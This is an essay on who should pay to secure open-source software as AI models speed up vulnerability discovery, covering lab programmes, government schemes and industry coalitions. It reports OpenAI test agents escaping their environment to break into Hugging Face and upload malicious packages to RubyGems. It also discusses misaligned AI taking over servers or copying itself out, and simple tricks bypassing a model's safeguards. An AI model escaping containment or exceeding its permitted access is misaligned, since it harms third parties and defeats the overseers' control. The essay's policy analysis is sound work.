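In Varian's simple model of a contest, a defender and an attacker each choose how hard to work, and the outcome depends on the difference between their efforts. If the defender's cost per unit of effort, divided by the value of success, is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter further attacks. If that ratio is higher for the defender, the defender has to work as hard as it can and the attacker keeps trying.

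Suppose a unit of defence costs $1 and the defender values success at $10, while a unit of attack costs $1 and the attacker values success at $5. The defender's ratio of cost to value is 0.1 and the attacker's is 0.2, so the attacker gives up. If AI cuts the cost of attack to 10 cents, the attacker's ratio falls to 0.02 and the defender is at a disadvantage. If AI also cuts the cost of defence to 10 cents, the defender's ratio falls to 0.01 and the attacker gives up again. The window is the period when defence has become cheap and attack has not. Free riding makes the defender's position worse, because a funder who counts only 2% of the total benefit has a ratio fifty times as high as one who counts all of it.

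People made this argument before the labs' programmes began. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposed that the federal government get labs to give defenders early and cheap access, so that they could fix open-source code "before bad actors can". In May 2025, Ee and Kraprayoon proposed small coalitions between AI developers and organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, as they recall in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026). All three organisations became Glasswing partners eleven months later.

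On 2 June 2026, Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that open-weight models were only a few months behind. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its maker can't monitor its use or withdraw it. "No company can do this alone," Brockman wrote, asking labs, security vendors and maintainers to share findings and fixes.

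The same month, OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* warned of "a limited window" and gave tasks to four groups: organisations of every kind, security companies, governments, and the labs. It asked the labs to provide model access, "significant funding", training and hands-on support, especially to defenders of critical infrastructure who lack resources. It also asked them to test software with permission, report flaws privately, supply verified fixes and share tools with open-source maintainers. The letter makes the public-good argument when it says that sharing lets one organisation's work protect many others. OpenAI sells the models that the letter urges everyone to adopt, so it has a commercial interest in the claim that time is short, but outsiders have been able to test that claim.

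### How the estimate held up

Mythos-like models arrived sooner than Anthropic predicted. Counting from June, its predicted range ran from December 2026 to June 2027, but Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in August. On 29 September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote of Mythos-like models in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that "those models have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 built a working attack in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's testing, compared with 14% for Mythos.

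Anthropic has an interest in this result too, since it justifies having held Mythos back, but government testers found much the same. The Straits Times reported that the US standards agency NIST put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems. In July, before GLM-5.3 came out, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reported that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

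Other measurements are less alarming. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a combined index from the research group Epoch AI and puts GLM-5.3, launched in August, level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos. The security firm Irregular, whose report the Straits Times article covers, saw GLM-5.3 complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate and somewhat different test. Kimi K3, another strong Chinese model, did worse. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) reports that in July it never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing, on any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off.

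One open-weight model came close to Mythos at building exploits within about three months of the forecast, but it still trails Mythos at running a whole attack. It is unclear whether "many" companies will reach that level by next June. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that the lag between release dates differs from the time attackers need to start using a new model. The practical window may therefore have stayed open somewhat longer.

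The leading labs have pulled ahead again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated network with stronger security controls than the one Mythos beat in April and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards off, both Astra models broke into it in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Each new generation seems to give the labs a new lead, which will be short if open models keep trailing by four to seven months. That favours scanning the same code again with every new model over a single clean-up.

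### What defenders did with the time

A head start helps only if defenders use it. The best evidence on the first window comes from Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, who used public records of disclosed vulnerabilities to compare large US firms with early access to Mythos against Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, and they took no longer than before to fix reported flaws. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of these firms' vulnerabilities within a month of disclosure. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms.

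The share of disclosed vulnerabilities that attackers exploited fell because more were disclosed, while the number exploited did not change, so the fall is less impressive than it sounds. Mosk reads the pattern as defenders getting to flaws before attackers did, and he may be right. The figures more firmly support the conclusion that publishing many more flaws did not lead to more attacks, which had been a real worry.

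He also found a side effect that the best-shot model would predict. Outside researchers, who earn bounties by reporting flaws, had no access to Mythos. After the launch, those who had worked only on the favoured firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They moved to code that Mythos had not searched rather than compete with a stronger searcher. Firms outside Glasswing therefore received some of its benefit.

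Mosk studied rich companies with security departments, and much open-source software has neither the money nor the department. His data also don't show whether users installed the patches. The labs are stronger mostly at finding vulnerabilities, and Anthropic itself wrote in June that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching them.

Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricting access to models with Covid-19 lockdowns, which bought valuable time because other people were making vaccines. China kept the virus out for two years, but it vaccinated too few of its elderly with vaccines that were too weak, and had a devastating wave of deaths when it reopened. Ee and Kraprayoon think restricted access could go the same way unless someone decides which defenders need help first, turns models into tools those defenders can use, and sends engineers to install them. They think labs lack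 the capacity and know-how to do that for hospitals and water utilities, and they want governments to lead. Schneier adds in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that if defenders can find flaws in old software but can't reliably patch them, attackers will concentrate on that software.

In his essay, OpenAI president Brockman describes asking a publicly available OpenAI model to check his personal website. In about 15 minutes it found 13 problems, including an outdated, insecure version of jQuery, a common open-source component. The model then fixed the problems in about an hour, which was possible because Brockman owned the site and nobody else had to agree to the changes.

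The objection is strong against using the window only to find flaws, but weaker against the timing argument itself, because installed fixes keep working after the window closes. The objection implies that a lab with a few months and a fixed budget should search less code and work on each flaw until the fix has reached servers.

### Hardening against a misaligned AI

Some people who worry about losing control of AI want hardening as a defense against misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Such a system would need computers and money if it tried to take control from people, and it could get them by breaking into servers. A flaw in Linux or OpenSSL exposes many servers at once, so fixing such flaws before a dangerous system exists would leave it with fewer and more difficult options. The fixes would also make it harder for the system to copy itself out of its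 developer's reach.

It seems unclear who first proposed that AI labs help secure shared software. *Patching ~All Security-Relevant Open-Source Software?*, by the blogger niplav, is one of the fuller treatments. It proposes that labs use their internal models to find and patch every flaw they can in security-relevant open-source software. It predates the labs' 2026 programmes, and it already treats the plan as familiar without crediting anyone. A newsletter writer who works on mathematically proving software correct replied that he was "almost centrally the guy" making the claim, though he usually hedged it more. That makes him a leading advocate, but he didn't say he originated the idea.

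niplav thought the plan worth doing and doubted that anyone would pay for it, with a median guess of about $1.9 billion. The post asked everyone who says that AI will protect us by fixing infrastructure to say also who will cover the bill. It assumed that attackers would be six to nine months behind the leading models, which was not far off.

An incident in the summer of 2026 gave the idea some support. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Brockman describes it, they combined previously unknown security flaws with account credentials that had leaked onto the internet. It was the kind of break-in the argument is about, though the agents were not trying to seize power. Better code would have closed part of their route, but it would not have stopped them from using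 the leaked credentials.

Patching open-source software doesn't stop every kind of attack. niplav lists flaws that lie partly or wholly in hardware, such as Spectre and Rowhammer, for which software fixes are slow or don't exist, and notes that AI chips have had less scrutiny than ordinary processors. Attackers can also get in by tricking people.

A more basic difficulty is that the AI to worry about would be stronger than the one that did the hardening. A 2028 model may find many holes in code that a 2026 model searched without finding any, and the AISI result, in which one generation failed every time and the next always succeeded, gives this some support. The usual reply is to rely on formal verification instead of searches. A programmer writes down exactly what the software must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code does it for every possible input. A stronger attacker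 can't find a counterexample to a correct proof. The newsletter writer likes this approach because people then need to trust only the specification and the checker, and the code can come from an AI that nobody trusts. That would matter if the model writing the patches were misaligned. Brockman also expects AI to make such proofs practical for software that people had found too hard to verify. However, a proof covers only what the specification mentions, and it assumes that the hardware works correctly.

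The newsletter writer doubted whether this was worth the money. He thought open-source software was "pretty hardened already" and pointed out that cURL had only 23 CVEs in 2023 and 18 in 2024. That was a reasonable view at the time. Since Anthropic's scans of open-source code, low CVE counts seem partly to reflect how little anyone had searched, though most of the scans' findings are still unreviewed.

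Preventing an AI takeover is the hardest public good to fund out of self-interest, because everyone alive benefits and any one company's share of the benefit is tiny. Labs differ from other companies because the AI would be theirs, which gives them a reason to act that comes from responsibility and not from the theory of public goods.

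## The case that labs owe help because they add to the risk and depend on the code

In the theory of public goods, a lab is like any other company that gains from a fix to OpenSSL, such as a bank. Some people think the lab owes more than the bank because labs' models write many of the reports that maintainers have to check, some attackers use the same models, and the labs built their businesses on open-source code.

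In June 2026 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, made this case directly to model developers. It welcomed the March grants but also wanted labs to build a "scaffolding of support" around open-source projects, with infrastructure, guidance and direct help for maintainers. It thought two smaller funders, the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund and GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, deserved backing similar to the Linux Foundation's. It also wanted new help to build on tools that already work, such as Google's OSS-Fuzz, which has tested critical projects continuously since 2016.

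The Council cared most about whether a project is healthy enough to respond to reports, for example whether its maintainers come from more than one organisation. By then, projects had patched only 97 of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported. The Council left open how much labs should give, for how long, and how they should split the cost, all of which depend on why labs owe anything.

### The cost of checking reports

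Under environmental law, whoever pollutes should pay for the damage. In open source, the nearest thing to pollution is a false bug report written with an AI tool, which someone else has to disprove. At cURL, the share of valid reports fell from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. If each report takes two hours to check, the time spent per real flaw rose from 12 hours to between 40 and 60. cURL ended its bug bounty in January 2026.

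In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pressure in 294 widely used repositories. They forecast how each project measure would have continued without the AI boom of 2025 and compared the forecast with what happened. Proposed changes increased, and maintainers accepted those from one-time contributors at a rate 18% below the forecast. This method can't separate the effect of AI tools from other changes in 2025, although maintainers did blame AI in the posts the researchers read. Many projects protected themselves by refusing outside contributions, which also shuts out newcomers who might have become maintainers, and paying for triage wouldn't fix that.

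It is less clear that labs should pay for false reports. In *OpenSourceShit Part 1*, Seuros quotes Daniel Stenberg, who leads cURL: "If we could, we would charge them for this waste of our time." Stenberg was talking about the people who send the reports. A lab that sells a general-purpose model is less directly involved, like a company that sells printers to junk mailers. The comparison slightly understates the lab's responsibility, because a lab could train its model to test a claimed flaw before writing it up, while a printer company has no similar way to prevent junk mail. I think labs therefore have a duty to improve their products, but only a weak duty to pay.

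Since spring 2026, more of the load has come from valid reports. In Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief technology officer, dates the change to Project Glasswing and the OpenAI programmes that followed it. OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. Labs now also send reports themselves or pay security firms to do it, so they can't attribute all of the load to their customers.

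Labs can answer that the flaws existed before the models. A project's programmers wrote the faulty code, and maintainers have traditionally treated a private report as a favour. *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) describes this view. Valsorda led the security team for the Go programming language, and he recalls telling new members that they owed reporters a prompt reply and credit in return.

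Finding flaws in a project's code helps its maintainers, but finding too many at once can overwhelm them. Suppose a project has 120 undiscovered flaws, outsiders find one a month, and the maintainers can fix four a month, so they keep up easily. If a new model finds all 120 in a week, the maintainers need two and a half years to fix them, and meanwhile anyone with a similar model can find the ones that remain. The lab created none of the flaws, but it caused the emergency, because its model found in a week what would have taken outsiders ten years.

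By this reasoning, the lab owes help until the backlog of unfixed bugs is short, in the form of tested patches, engineers or money for wages. That is less than the lasting support the Atlantic Council asked for, though each stronger model may create a new backlog.

### Whether others would have found the flaws

Valsorda goes further, arguing that outside reports have lost most of their value. He writes that language models are now about as good as almost any security researcher, and that maintainers and attackers can both run them. Duplicate reports are evidence for his view. In May Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Two teams also reported the cause of PHP's worst flaw on the same day. If others would have found a flaw anyway, a lab would have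 spared the maintainers very little trouble by not reporting it.

Valsorda probably overstated how equal access was. When he wrote in June, the best public models were well behind Mythos at building exploits. A lab that reaches Mythos's level first brings the emergency forward by at least the months its rivals need to catch up, and it has some responsibility for that.

If every lab could use this excuse, none would take responsibility for the load they produced together. Anthropic could say that OpenAI would have found the flaws, and OpenAI could say the same of Anthropic. It seems fairer to treat the labs as a group and divide the cost, perhaps by how much each earns from its models. That would also avoid arguments about whose model wrote which report.

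Valsorda's point matters more for what kind of help labs should give. He thinks outsiders can't contribute much to triage unless the project already trusts them, since sorting through a stranger's reports is about as much work as sorting through a model's raw output. If he is right, a lab does more good by paying someone the maintainers already know than by sending patches from engineers they have never met.

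### Help for attackers

Labs' models also make attacks cheaper. The Atlantic Council cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that generative AI is helping North Korean hackers disguise malicious code inside trusted packages. Grants to maintainers wouldn't undo the help that models give attackers, so that help is the best argument for releasing models more slowly.

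The US government held back Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for a time because of their hacking abilities. Joshua Saxe, a former AI security lead at Meta who has since co-founded a security company, thinks releasing them faster would have been a net positive. He told ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter, that defenders had been using AI to fix tens of thousands of vulnerabilities while attackers still relied mostly on tricking people and on flaws that were already public.

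His evidence is weaker on the second kind of attack. A $2,000 exploit most helps hackers who depend on public flaws, because they can use it against everyone who hasn't yet installed the patch. Saxe also expects national militaries to adapt open-weight models for hacking eventually. The case for delay therefore depends on what attackers are doing at the time. A lab could reasonably delay one model and not the next, but paying for patches makes sense whether or not it delays a release.

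### Damage by a lab's own systems

A lab cannot blame a customer when its own system does the damage. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported an intrusion by an AI agent, and five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its models had carried out the break-in.

OpenAI helped with the investigation, contributed to Hugging Face's account of what went wrong, and gave Hugging Face's security team access to restricted models. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but its chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Intent matters little to the duty to repair damage, since someone who accidentally breaks a window still owes the owner a new one.

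A smaller incident came closer to core infrastructure. RubyGems is the community-run package registry for the Ruby programming language. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*, by Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey, reports that agents OpenAI was testing uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to the registry on 11 May. RubyGems had to stop new sign-ups for four days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident*. Outside researchers made the attack public in September. OpenAI confirmed it, described the agents' activity as "benign tasks", and promised to investigate further.

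OpenAI's agents caused the trouble at RubyGems, so OpenAI owes the registry for it, preferably in money or staff time, whether or not the registry already had flaws that someone else might have found. However, OpenAI owes this help only to the victims and only up to the size of the damage, so the duty doesn't cover Nginx or the Linux kernel. The duty also calls first for prevention. Saxe thinks that known measures, such as better isolation and having someone watch the models, would have stopped the escapes at OpenAI and similar ones at other organisations.

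### What labs take from open source

Apart from any harm they cause, labs also benefit from open source. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) cites authors at the ACM, a professional society for computing, who say that phones, cars, cloud services and AI platforms all contain open-source code and that most of its users never pay. Labs have benefited further by training their models on public code, and they now sell those models to programmers.

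The obvious objection is that the programmers who released the code gave permission to use it, so it would be odd to ask for something in return later. Some programmers dispute that their licences cover training, and have gone to court over it. The philosopher Robert Nozick made a more general objection in the 1970s. He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns broadcasting on it, and denied that someone who had enjoyed listening must therefore give up a day to run it. Labs are in a weaker position than Nozick's listener because they went looking for the code and chose to build on it. I doubt that this creates an enforceable obligation, but it does make refusing to contribute look unfair.

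It is harder to say how much a lab should pay, because many other companies benefit from the code just as much. If a lab gets 2% of the benefit and patching all the important code costs $1.9 billion, niplav's median guess, then the lab's fair share is $38 million and everyone else owes the rest. Other companies have started to contribute. Infosecurity Magazine lists at least five new coalitions to deal with the flood of reports, including ones from IBM and Red Hat, the security firm Chainguard, and Nvidia. Their efforts don't reduce the labs' share, but they weaken any claim that labs should pay the whole cost.

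Labs would also owe different people for training than for everyday use. A model learns from millions of repositories, most of which matter little to anyone's security, so a debt for training would be owed to a vast number of programmers. A debt for use would be owed to the projects that labs rely on, such as Linux and Python. Neither debt gives a lab much reason to single out the projects that most need hardening. Both are reasons to give cash that maintainers can spend on ordinary upkeep, and Anthropic's gift to the Python Software Foundation fits that description better than any of the credit programmes.

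### Attacks that reached the labs

On 31 March 2026, hackers who had hijacked a developer's account published two infected versions of Axios, a JavaScript library that programs use to send web requests. *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), an article from the unrelated news site Axios, reports that Google linked the wider campaign to a North Korean group.

An automated process at OpenAI downloaded one of the infected versions. That process had access to the certificate that shows a Mac app comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the attackers probably didn't get the certificate, but the company replaced it and asked everyone with its Mac apps to update by 8 May. OpenAI traced the incident to a mistake in its own configuration, which included no waiting period before it accepted new packages.

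OpenAI was still introducing that waiting period in May when another attack, on the TanStack JavaScript packages, reached two employees' computers that didn't have the new settings. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers stole a limited number of credentials, and the company had to replace its signing certificates again. The same attack reached the French lab Mistral (2026) through a developer's computer. An automated worm then published infected versions of Mistral's own packages, which stayed up for a few hours.

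Attackers have also targeted the labs' customers. In October they released a malicious version of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting to many companies' AI models that programmers download about 23 million times a week. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the malicious version searched for login files for Codex, Claude and Gemini.

These attacks give labs a selfish reason to help, which the Atlantic Council uses to close its argument. A lab can accept that reason without agreeing that it caused anything or owes anyone. But that reason supports a different kind of help from most of what labs have offered. As the Council notes, worms like the one that spread through TanStack target the accounts and systems that projects use to release code, not flaws in the code itself. Scanning Axios with even the best model would probably not have stopped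 the March attack, which began with a hijacked account. Fixing flaws would still help somewhat, since LiteLLM suspects that its attacker got in through a recently patched vulnerability.

A lab can also protect itself with little effort and without helping anybody else. The infected version of LiteLLM was on PyPI for less than two hours, so a company that waited a day before installing new versions would have avoided it. But waiting works only if somebody else examines the package first. If everyone waited a day, an infected version could go unnoticed for that day. That gives labs a reason to pay for people or tools that inspect new packages as they arrive, at least on PyPI, which a non-profit runs. Microsoft owns the JavaScript registry npm and can afford its own inspectors.

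Self-interest gives labs much less reason to help secure software they hardly use. OpenAI's programmers download JavaScript and Python packages every day, so an attack on either language's package registry could easily reach them again, but a flaw in PHP mostly endangers other people's websites.

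## The case that governments and the software's users should carry the cost

If PHP's flaws mostly endanger other people's websites, perhaps the owners of those websites, or the governments responsible for public safety, should pay for the fixes. Taxes could cover the work, as they do for street lighting, or the software's users could pay for it directly.

AI labs are a tiny fraction of those who depend on open-source code. Splitting niplav's $1.9 billion estimate among three labs would cost each about $633 million, while splitting it among 2,000 large companies would cost each $950,000, roughly what a few security engineers cost for a year.

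Gifts are an unreliable way to fund work that never ends. The lab-funded security post at PHP lasts six months. Donated credits can be used only while the donor's models are running, whereas a maintainer on a public salary could keep working through a shutdown. In June the US government made Anthropic take Mythos offline over security worries and relented only weeks later, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

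### Grants from governments

The best-known public programme is Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which began as a fund in 2022. It pays for specified work on open-source software, such as PHP's 2024 audit. By late 2024 it had committed a little over €23 million to about 60 projects. One government was therefore committing around €11 million a year, close to the $12.5 million that seven contributors put into the March pool.

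The EU's own grants tend to be smaller. NLnet, a Dutch foundation, distributes EU research money to open-source developers from a fund of about €21 million that opened in 2024. A first grant is usually between €5,000 and €50,000, and even €50,000 would not pay an average PHP Foundation contractor for a year.

Stenberg, cURL's lead developer, said of Germany's grants in CyberScoop's *Open-source security is posing challenges governments can’t easily solve* that money doesn't always speed up repairs, and that it depends on the size of the project. A small team may have nobody free to train a new developer, so a grant might take a year to produce a second person who can judge a patch. That is a reason to start paying early and continue, which a government can do more easily than a company running a six-month programme.

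Governments free-ride too. Germany has roughly 4% of the world economy, so if it gets 4% of the benefit from safer PHP, other countries get the remaining 96%. A government that counted only its own citizens' gains would, like a lab, stop funding far too soon.

The most ambitious US plan is the Institute for Progress's *Operation Patchlight* (2025). It makes the usual free-rider argument and adds that an attacker can make millions from one flaw in shared code. The plan calls for defenders to get early access to AI models and for $2.4 billion in direct funding over three years. Of this, $1.4 billion would go to non-profits that secure open-source code, with funding rising from $100 million in late 2025 to $1 billion in 2027. That money would pay for scanning and for people to inspect patches and contact maintainers. The other $1 billion would pay companies and non-profits to build AI tools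 for defenders such as hospitals and power plants.

IFP also wanted the labs to contribute, by giving the government at least $1 billion a year in free or discounted AI for five years. The total, $5 billion at list prices, is more than twice the direct funding. In September 2026 OpenAI volunteered about one year's worth. The public money has not arrived. CyberScoop reported in June that the government's open-source security experts had mostly left, that the White House's open-source initiative showed no visible activity, and that a bill on the subject had been stuck in Congress since 2022.

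### Gold Eagle

In July the US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that coordinates repairs to software vulnerabilities. President Trump had ordered it six weeks earlier, on 2 June. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Companies and agencies submit flaws through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University. Staff check that the flaws are real and remove duplicates, then engineers from government and industry decide which to fix first and work on the fixes.

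The White House (2026) described Gold Eagle as running on the federal government's "existing authorities and resources", so it seems to have brought no new money. It mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix flaws, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

Most of the outside experts in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) doubted that the clearinghouse would do much. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, said the Carnegie Mellon centre lacked the analysts for a programme of this size. Without more funding, reports could wait weeks or months. She also warned that a single store of unpatched flaws would be a "juicy target" for hackers. Dan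 Lorenc, who heads the security firm Chainguard, expected most people to keep reporting flaws to maintainers first.

The same experts saw more use in Gold Eagle's other job, telling power grid operators and banks which patches to install first. Governments have some knowledge of which industries foreign hackers are targeting, which labs and volunteer maintainers can't easily match. This is a better argument for public involvement than triage, which labs and security firms can do at least as well.

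By late October the clearinghouse was still preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, with an AI system to sort them, CISA official Jay Gazlay said, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. Officials seem to have published no count of flaws fixed. Gazlay also said that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored", but he was advising agencies on which patches to install. A maintainer has less freedom to ignore a flaw, because one that is harmless in one agency's network may be dangerous in another's.

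### Duties on companies that sell products

A government can also make companies that sell products containing open-source software pay for security work on it. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, a company that sells a product containing software is responsible for the open-source code inside it. The company must fix vulnerabilities for as long as it supports the product, normally at least five years. If it finds a flaw in an open-source component, it must tell the maintainer, and if it writes a fix, it must share the code. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

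The Act's first duty took effect on 11 September 2026. It requires manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are already using, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most of the other duties start in December 2027. Volunteers who give code away outside any business are exempt, and foundations that support open-source projects have lighter duties and face no fines. Linux Foundation Europe and OpenSSF have been helping both groups prepare since January 2025.

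Few policies follow the user-pays principle as closely as the Act, but it has one large gap. It covers products, so a firm that sells routers containing Linux and OpenSSL has to help repair that software. It mostly leaves out websites, and a hosting company that runs PHP for a million customers isn't selling them PHP as a product. The software most in need of money in October would therefore gain little. AI labs fall under the Act when they sell desktop apps in Europe, but they have the same obligations as any other seller.

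In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris goes further, recommending liability laws for commercial vendors, public money for maintainers, and a rule that diverts a percentage of the profit from closed-source products to the open-source libraries they use. "Voluntary investment is clearly not sufficient", she writes. She doesn't suggest a percentage, but even at 0.1%, a company with $10 billion in profit would pay $10 million, about as much cash as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have together given since January. A levy on profit would miss some of the heaviest users, though, since a company that spends everything it earns on new chips would owe nothing.

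### Companies that scan what they use

On 23 October, two days after the PHP release, Quintin (2026) argued in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* that users should pay. Quintin, who works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote that open-source projects need more money and more people and that "corporations should be contributing both." He addressed companies in general and did not single out the labs. He described the maintainers as a small number of volunteers working in their free time, which leaves out PHP's paid contractors.

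One way for a company to contribute people is to have its own security staff repair the components it uses. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, divide the cost of dealing with vulnerabilities into five parts:

C_total = C_G + C_V + C_I + C_R + C_T

AI has sharply reduced the work of generating possible findings. The work of checking them, showing how much damage they could do, preparing patches and tests, and reviewing and releasing fixes has fallen less, and in open source it often lands on maintainers, who do it unpaid. Pesoli and colleagues propose that any organisation that scans an open-source component should generate and check the findings and prepare patches and tests before it contacts the maintainers, leaving them only their own review and release work.

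The size of the shift depends on how many findings turn out to be wrong. When Anthropic searched Firefox with an earlier Claude model, it sent 112 reports to Mozilla, the browser's developer, which accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. Suppose a company gets the same results from scanning an open-source library, the search costs $10,000, and everyone's time costs $150 an hour. Checking each report takes one hour, preparing each patch takes four, and a maintainer needs two more to review and release it. This example omits C_I for simplicity.

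| Work | Cost | Who pays if the company sends raw reports | Who pays if it sends checked fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the code | $10,000 | Company | Company |
| Checking 112 reports | $16,800 | Maintainers | Company |
| Preparing 22 patches | $13,200 | Maintainers | Company |
| Reviewing and releasing 22 patches | $6,600 | Maintainers | Maintainers |

The total is $46,600 in both cases, or about $2,100 per fix. But the maintainers' share falls from $36,600 to $6,600, and their time from 244 hours to 44. Pesoli and colleagues want people to judge such work by accepted fixes per maintainer-hour, which rises from 0.09 to 0.5 in this example.

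Valsorda argued that maintainers may not trust a stranger's checking. If they spent an extra hour on each of the 22 real flaws, they would need 66 hours in all, about a quarter of the original time. The proposal would therefore still save them time, as long as the company filters out the false reports honestly.

This approach runs into more trouble when many companies follow it at once. If fifty banks each scanned the same library and prepared the same 22 patches, they would spend $2 million in total on work that one bank could do for $40,000, and the maintainers would receive up to fifty versions of each fix. Users have to share the work to avoid this duplication.

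### Akrites

The largest attempt to share the cost is Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched on 25 June. It had 20 founding members, counting GitHub separately from Microsoft. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS, the banks Citi and JPMorganChase, the telecoms companies Ericsson and Vodafone, and several security firms. The Rust Foundation, which supports the Rust programming language, is the only member that represents an open-source project.

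*Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026) reports that each member must provide between one and ten engineers and pay a fee based on its membership level. Twenty members would supply 20 to 200 engineers, though it isn't clear how many would work on Akrites full-time. For comparison, Trail of Bits assigned 25 engineers to the first week of its work for OpenAI. If every member sent the same number, the three labs would supply 15% of the engineers, and companies that mainly use open-source code would supply much of the rest. Alpha-Omega is providing the seed money, some of which came from the labs in March.

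Akrites works through a shared response team. Only the people assigned to a report can see it, according to The Decoder's *Linux Foundation and 20 tech giants launch Akrites to fix open-source flaws*. They check it, merge it with any duplicates and work with the maintainers on a fix. Help Net Security's *Critical open-source projects get a new security framework* (2026) adds that the team contacts affected organisations and prepares the public advisory before anyone publishes the details. The team's software is based on VINCE, the platform Gold Eagle uses, with AI models added to spot duplicates and draft patches.

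Each additional company that knows of an unpatched flaw makes a leak more likely, as the members said in Akrites' *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*. But they also promised to help operators of critical infrastructure install fixes before attackers strike, and helping an operator prepare means telling someone there about the flaw. The more users a flaw affects, the harder it is to keep it secret while helping operators prepare.

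Some open-source developers were suspicious at first. On a security mailing list in July, one of them passed on a rumour that Akrites would take over any project that failed to fix its code fast enough. In *Re: Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, Wheeler (2026) replied that Akrites would act as "maintainer of last resort" only where a package had no active maintainer. Wheeler works at the Linux Foundation, though not on Akrites, and the launch announcement is consistent with his account. However, the announcement doesn't specify who decides that a maintainer is inactive, and a volunteer on a three-week holiday could look inactive to a bank that urgently needs a flaw fixed.

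Akrites has produced few results so far. Two months after the launch, it had received thousands of reports, and its chief technology officer, Christopher Robinson, estimated that 30% were duplicates. If there were 3,000 reports and each duplicate took a maintainer two hours, removing the duplicates would save 1,800 hours, about a year of one person's work. But in August the team had only a first draft of its tools and still had to test their security. Robinson expected to start taking automated reports in September, and there seems to be no published count of fixes since. The members have said that they will measure success by how many systems install a patch, which will be much harder to count than the patches themselves.

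### Fixes for paying customers

Other joint efforts charge for protection. Project Lightwell, from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, has $5 billion and 20,000 engineers behind it, according to the companies. A bank, for example, can submit a flaw in the exact version of a package it runs, and Red Hat will write a fix for that version and coordinate it with the original project. Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* reports that the project has fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries since June. Large companies build these libraries into their own programs, so the fixes do little for web servers or kernels.

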